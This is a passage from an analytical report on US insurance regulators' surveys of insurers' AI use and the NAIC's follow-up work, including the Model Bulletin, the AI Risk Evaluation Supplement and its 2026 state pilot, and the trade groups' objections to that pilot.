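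The health survey counted companies, not models. Of the 78 insurers using AI/ML, 43 develop it internally with third-party components, 12 leave development to a third party and 10 develop it jointly with one. In total, 65 (83%) involve a third party, eight develop everything themselves and five answered "N/A". Humphreys describes these results as shares of models, writing that 55% of models were developed internally with third-party components, but the 55% is 43 of 78 companies. An insurer with one purchased component and fifty models of its own counts the same as an insurer with a single model, so the health figures cannot be compared with the auto and life figures.

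Insurers that depend on vendors can also answer "yes" to bias testing without testing the models they rely on most. One health insurer said it tests for bias in the applications it builds or manages itself, but its survey answers mainly concerned models that third parties produce and manage. Another was only beginning to identify which vendor products it would need to audit.

Insurers' oversight of vendors ranges from strict to barely started. One insurer puts vendors' models through the same review board as its own and periodically surveys its vendors to check whether they have added AI since the contract began. Another bars vendors from using AI in administrative services without its written consent. Others wrote "Evolving Process" or "We are in the midst of defining this" about their own oversight.

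Most insurers said their vendor contracts do not limit how open they can be with regulators. Among health insurers, 60 reported no such limits and 11 reported some. Humphreys's 85% is 60 out of the 71 that answered. Out of all 84 insurers in this part of the survey, the share is 71%. Among life insurers, 93% to 96% reported no limits, depending on the area.

When regulators drafted a tool for examining insurers' AI, the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association cited confidentiality agreements in asking them to make naming AI vendors optional, according to Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates for Less Regulation of AI by States*. The association may have been speaking for the minority of insurers whose vendor contracts restrict disclosure, or some insurers may have overlooked such clauses when they filled in the survey. Even if its contract has no restrictions, an insurer can't disclose details of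 a model that the vendor never gave it.

### What consumers are told and can correct

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a federal law, gives people rights over credit reports and similar files, including the right to dispute errors. Insurers' models can also use data the act doesn't cover, such as online activity. The life and health surveys asked insurers whether consumers know what data of this kind a company collects and how it uses them, and whether consumers can correct mistakes.

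| | Life: pricing and underwriting | Life: marketing | Life: risk management | Health: most areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers are told | 38 of 93 (41%) | 34 of 93 (37%) | 21 of 93 (23%) | 30 of 84 (36%) |
| Consumers can correct data | 37 of 80 (46%) | 27 of 79 (34%) | 20 of 78 (26%) | 37 of 41 (90%) |

Humphreys gives the health figure for correction as 44% (37 of 84). But only four companies answered "no", and the other 43 left the question blank, perhaps because they use no such data. The 44% is close to the 46% for life pricing and underwriting only because the health figure includes blanks as "no" and the life figure excludes them.

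At least seven health insurers let consumers correct their data but did not report telling them what data they collect. Consumers who don't know an insurer has their data can make little use of a right to correct it. Of the 48 health insurers that answered, only 11 tell doctors and other providers how and when they or their vendors use AI.

These answers also cast doubt on the governance figures. In life pricing and underwriting, 56 insurers reported a transparency practice, which the survey defined as including notice to consumers about data not covered by the FCRA. Only 38 said that consumers are made aware of such data. In health pricing and plan design, the numbers are 53 and 30. At least 18 life insurers and 23 health insurers therefore reported the practice without confirming that consumers receive the notice it is supposed to include.

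Seventy-four of 94 life insurers have a process for contesting an adverse underwriting decision, though only 38 log how many people use it. Among health insurers, 24 of 84 have such a process. Many of the others may have no such decisions to contest, because federal law bars insurers from refusing comprehensive health cover on the basis of an applicant's health.

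## What regulators did with the findings

Regulators released the auto survey report on 8 December 2022 with a list of steps the NAIC could take next. Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Fall 2022 National Meeting Highlights* (2022) gives six:

1. Decide which subjects need more study, such as how much models decide, what data insurers use and how they document governance.
2. Create a risk hierarchy to show where models need more governance and oversight.
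3. Evaluate what consumers can do about the data insurers hold on them.
4. Evaluate the rules on third-party models and data.
5. Evaluate concerns about vendor concentration (many insurers relying on the same few suppliers).
6. Decide whether more white papers on best practice would be useful.

Only the risk hierarchy would have produced something new. The other five proposals called for regulators to look into a subject, so it is hard to tell when any of them was complete.

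Five days later, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, presented a list of questions that regulators could use to evaluate insurers' models and to develop rules for vendors. Some were about insurers' or vendors' models, and regulators could put them to either type of company. Others covered how insurers use third-party models and data. The public had 62 days to comment, until 13 February 2023. The questions address the fourth step on the auto list, but it is very unlikely that regulators wrote them in response to the report, which was only five days old. They could have drawn on the auto insurers' answers, which had been due more than a year earlier.

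### The Model Bulletin

The NAIC adopted its Model Bulletin in December 2023. It is a template notice that a state's insurance department can issue to insurers, and it creates no new law. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's commissioner, discussed the draft in August 2023 and said regulators had chosen a bulletin because existing state law already applies to decisions that insurers make with AI, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2023).

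Under the draft, regulators would expect insurers to have governance and risk management policies in proportion to their use of AI, and to vet their AI vendors. Insurers would be responsible for what those vendors' models do. The draft also described the information and documents regulators might request when investigating a company.

The drafting of the bulletin overlapped with the surveys. Regulators first discussed the bulletin at the late 2022 national meeting where they presented the auto results. One morning in August 2023, Gaffney presented the home results to the Working Group, and the committee heard comments on the draft later that day. The life results came out in the month regulators adopted the bulletin, too late to have much effect on the text.

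Birrane does not mention the surveys when describing the drafting, and the legal reasons Birrane gives would apply whether 20% or 90% of insurers used AI. The surveys probably still had some influence, since Gaffney and Ommen sat on the committee and knew the results well. But the claim that the surveys led to the Model Bulletin is based on timing and shared personnel, not on any statement by the regulators.

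Consumer representatives thought the draft was too weak. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor, objected that it only encouraged insurers to have a written AI programme. He wanted both the programme and testing to be compulsory. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, an advocacy group, compared the draft to supervising insurers' solvency through governance alone, without the standard capital measure that lets regulators compare hundreds of companies. Trade groups mostly welcomed the focus on governance but warned that smaller insurers would struggle with the vendor provisions. Jim Hodges of the National Alliance of Life Companies said vendors may be less willing to change contract terms for a small insurer than for a large one.

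Counts of the states that have adopted the Bulletin differ. Hilton reported 23 states and the District of Columbia in March 2025. Two months later, NAIC quoted Humphreys as saying that "nearly 30 states" had enacted it. Openlayer (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports 25 states as of July 2026, with eight more in the process. Humphreys may have included states with their own AI rules, or rounded up. "Nearly 30" is the figure to attribute to the NAIC, but "about half the states" is safer because it roughly matches all three figures.

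### The health survey's next steps

Humphreys ends the health memo with a list of potential next steps, some already under way in May 2025. Regulators would explore how much decision-making insurers leave to models, evaluate the rules on third-party models and determine whether more white papers would be useful. All three had been on the auto list two and a half years earlier, so regulators evidently did not consider them finished.

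The memo also says regulators would collect views on two newer subjects, disclosure to consumers and prohibited practices. On disclosure, they had to decide whether insurers, vendors or both should tell consumers about AI, and what the disclosure should say, where it should appear, what format it should take and how often it should be given.

The NAIC's press release on the health results comes closer than any other official text to crediting a survey. In it, Humphreys calls the survey "a key milestone" and invites comments on whether to pursue a model law, a template that state legislatures can enact. The model law would give more detail on what regulators expect in governance, transparency and consumer protection. Humphreys presents the survey and the request for comments as parts of the same work, but doesn't say that any survey result prompted the request.

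The Working Group discussed next steps for a model law on 29 September 2025, according to NAIC. At its meetings in June, July and August 2026, it took up a set of questions for examining insurers' AI and heard outside speakers on AI governance. The records of those meetings list no action on a model law.

Under that set of questions, an insurer has to show how it promotes consumer awareness of AI "as appropriate", and whether it trains employees about AI and defines prohibited practices, "if any". The questions are about an insurer's own policies, so an insurer that tells its customers nothing about AI, like many in the health survey, would have to reveal that to the regulator but would not have to change it. None of the questions covers whether consumers can correct their data, the subject of the third step on the auto list.

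Regulators' work on vendors has moved closer to a new rule. *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that a separate NAIC group on third-party data and models met in March 2026 to discuss revisions to its proposed framework. The proposal includes a registry of companies that supply insurers with AI models and datasets, which Alston Privacy says is meant to show regulators what insurers use. The surveys had given regulators some of this information, including the auto survey's count of more than 70 vendors.

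A list of vendors would settle the question of concentration only if it also showed which insurers depend on each one. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the Working Group in August 2026 that each insurer may see only its own dependence on a vendor, while a single weakness at that vendor could affect many insurers at once.

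### The AI Systems Evaluation Tool

The set of questions began in 2025 as the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. By August 2026 the Working Group had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), which notes that it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Regulators can use it when they examine an insurer's finances or its treatment of customers. Version 5.0, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has four parts:

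| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies |
|---|---|
| A: extent of use | The number of AI systems in each business area; the number of models that directly affect consumers or have a material financial effect; a list of models with their risk levels |
| B: governance | Its AI programme, described in a narrative or through a checklist that cites documents and page numbers |
| C: high-risk models | Fifteen items on each model, including its purpose, developer, limitations, tests, date of last test and any regulatory action over its use |
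| D: data | The use and source of each type of data, such as criminal convictions, social media, voice analysis and race, with the names of outside suppliers |

A regulator may start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer's AI use is limited or low-risk. For example, if an insurer reports during an examination of claims handling that it uses AI only in marketing, the regulator could skip the other exhibits and continue with the ordinary examination handbook.

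The format would fix several weaknesses in the survey data. In Exhibit A, insurers count generalized linear models (GLMs) separately from generative or agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) and from other models, so regulators could tell an old pricing formula from a chatbot. The life insurer that answered the accountability question with only "AI Steering Committee" would have to cite a page in a document. In Exhibit C, insurers must explain how they test a model and when they last tested it, whereas in the health survey they could just answer "yes".

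Exhibit C is also the closest to the risk hierarchy that regulators proposed in 2022, but insurers draw up the ranking themselves. Two companies could use the same model and only one of them class it as high-risk. Regulators can ask each company to explain its method, which helps them spot a lenient ranking but does not give them a common scale.

The tool's statement of purpose attributes the tool to an instruction from the Working Group's parent committee and does not mention the surveys. There is circumstantial evidence of a connection, since the same Working Group is responsible for both and insurers must classify each high-risk model as automating, augmenting or supporting decisions, as they did in the life survey. But regulators could have reused these categories without relying on the survey's results.

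The main difference for insurers is that regulators use answers to the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to assess a company's risks, whereas the states promised not to use survey responses to judge compliance. Answers to the tool also affect "the nature, timing and extent" of further examination. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* describes a request as an early "exam-style inquiry". Responses to both the tool and the surveys are confidential. The tool is also a poor replacement for the surveys as a source of statistics, because each state chooses which companies to question and can change the questions.

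### The 2026 pilot

Twelve states have been piloting the tool since March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Ten of them had taken part in at least one survey. The other two, California and Florida, were among the largest insurance markets missing from the survey group.

Some states used the tool in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a stand-alone questionnaire. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers would take part, but regulators had not yet settled the pilot's structure. The NAIC's August 2026 minutes give the number of participating states but not of insurers.

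The pilot was due to run through September, though some states expected to need longer. Regulators planned to release version 5.0 for 30 days of public comment in September and version 6.0 for 14 days in October, then consider adopting version 7.0 at the NAIC's fall meeting.

On 17 September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was broadening the pilot's scope. This probably refers to version 5.0, which added guidance on machine learning, with GLMs as the example, according to the summary of changes in NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. "Expands" may overstate the change, because the draft that insurers commented on in late 2025 already mentioned machine learning in its opening lines. But version 5.0 does classify GLMs as a machine learning technique that needs effective governance, whereas regulators had excluded them from the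 auto and home surveys.

### The dispute with the trade groups

Insurers' trade groups had opposed new tools before this one existed. At a March 2025 meeting, Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) urged regulators to assess how well the Model Bulletin was working before considering anything further. Humphreys disagreed and said "we must go faster", partly because state legislatures were starting to write differing AI laws.

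In December 2025, groups representing life, health, property and reinsurance companies objected to the pilot in a joint letter. They complained that regulators could choose whether to take part while companies could not, that the pilot had no end date and that a company could face penalties for what it disclosed. Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle (2025), in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, added ACLI's more detailed requests. Ommen replied that the tool was optional for regulators, that the pilot itself would be "very instructive" and that they would consider refinements afterwards. Version 5.0 and the pilot's timetable show which requests succeeded:

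| Request | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let companies choose whether to take part | No such option in version 5.0; regulators should cite their legal authority when they request information |
| Do not use pilot answers for compliance | No such promise in version 5.0 |
| Set an end date | Planned to run through September, with some flexibility |
| Make a separate tool for financial examinations | One tool for both kinds of examination |
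| Accept answers already given to another state | Regulators may accept them if still current |
| Accept a company's existing list of models | The company may suggest it in place of Exhibit A |
| Leave out systems that do not make autonomous decisions | Exhibit A counts models that suggest an answer to a person |
| Remove Exhibit D | Still included |

The trade groups had more success with their requests about paperwork than with those about scope. The request about autonomous decisions would have had the most effect on what regulators can see. By Gaffney's figures, life insurers automate only 18% of their marketing models, so most of the rest could have dropped out of Exhibit A. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association wanted naming vendors to be optional, but it also seems to have made little progress, since Exhibits C and D both have fields for vendors' names.

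Gyger and colleagues wanted a separate financial tool because the two kinds of examination differ in purpose, procedure and legal authority, and because the draft was better suited to judging effects on consumers than to judging an insurer's finances. They also proposed removing financial items from the existing tool, since the Model Bulletin deals with outcomes for consumers. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland also found the tool wider in scope than the Bulletin, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. Regulators kept both purposes in the tool, which fits the committee's instruction to cover financial as well as consumer risks.

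The disagreement over compliance is harder to resolve. The trade groups asked for the same protection that companies had in the surveys. Without it, a health insurer that admitted in the survey to having no specific AI audits might answer an examiner more carefully. But regulators could hardly ignore any evidence of harm to customers that they found during the pilot. The pilot plan leaves states free to take other regulatory action on AI (NAIC, 2026).

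### California and Connecticut

California is one of two states that have since taken steps of their own. In November 2026, its insurance department began asking insurers about their use of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The request could reach insurers that sell only in California, which the four surveys did not cover.

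Connecticut, which took part in all four surveys, proposed in December ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and a requirement that insurers be able to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Kochenburger and Birnbaum had wanted testing in the Model Bulletin. In the health survey, 21 of 84 insurers did not test outcomes for bias. It is hard to tell from the other surveys how many auto, home and life insurers would have to start testing under a rule like Connecticut's.
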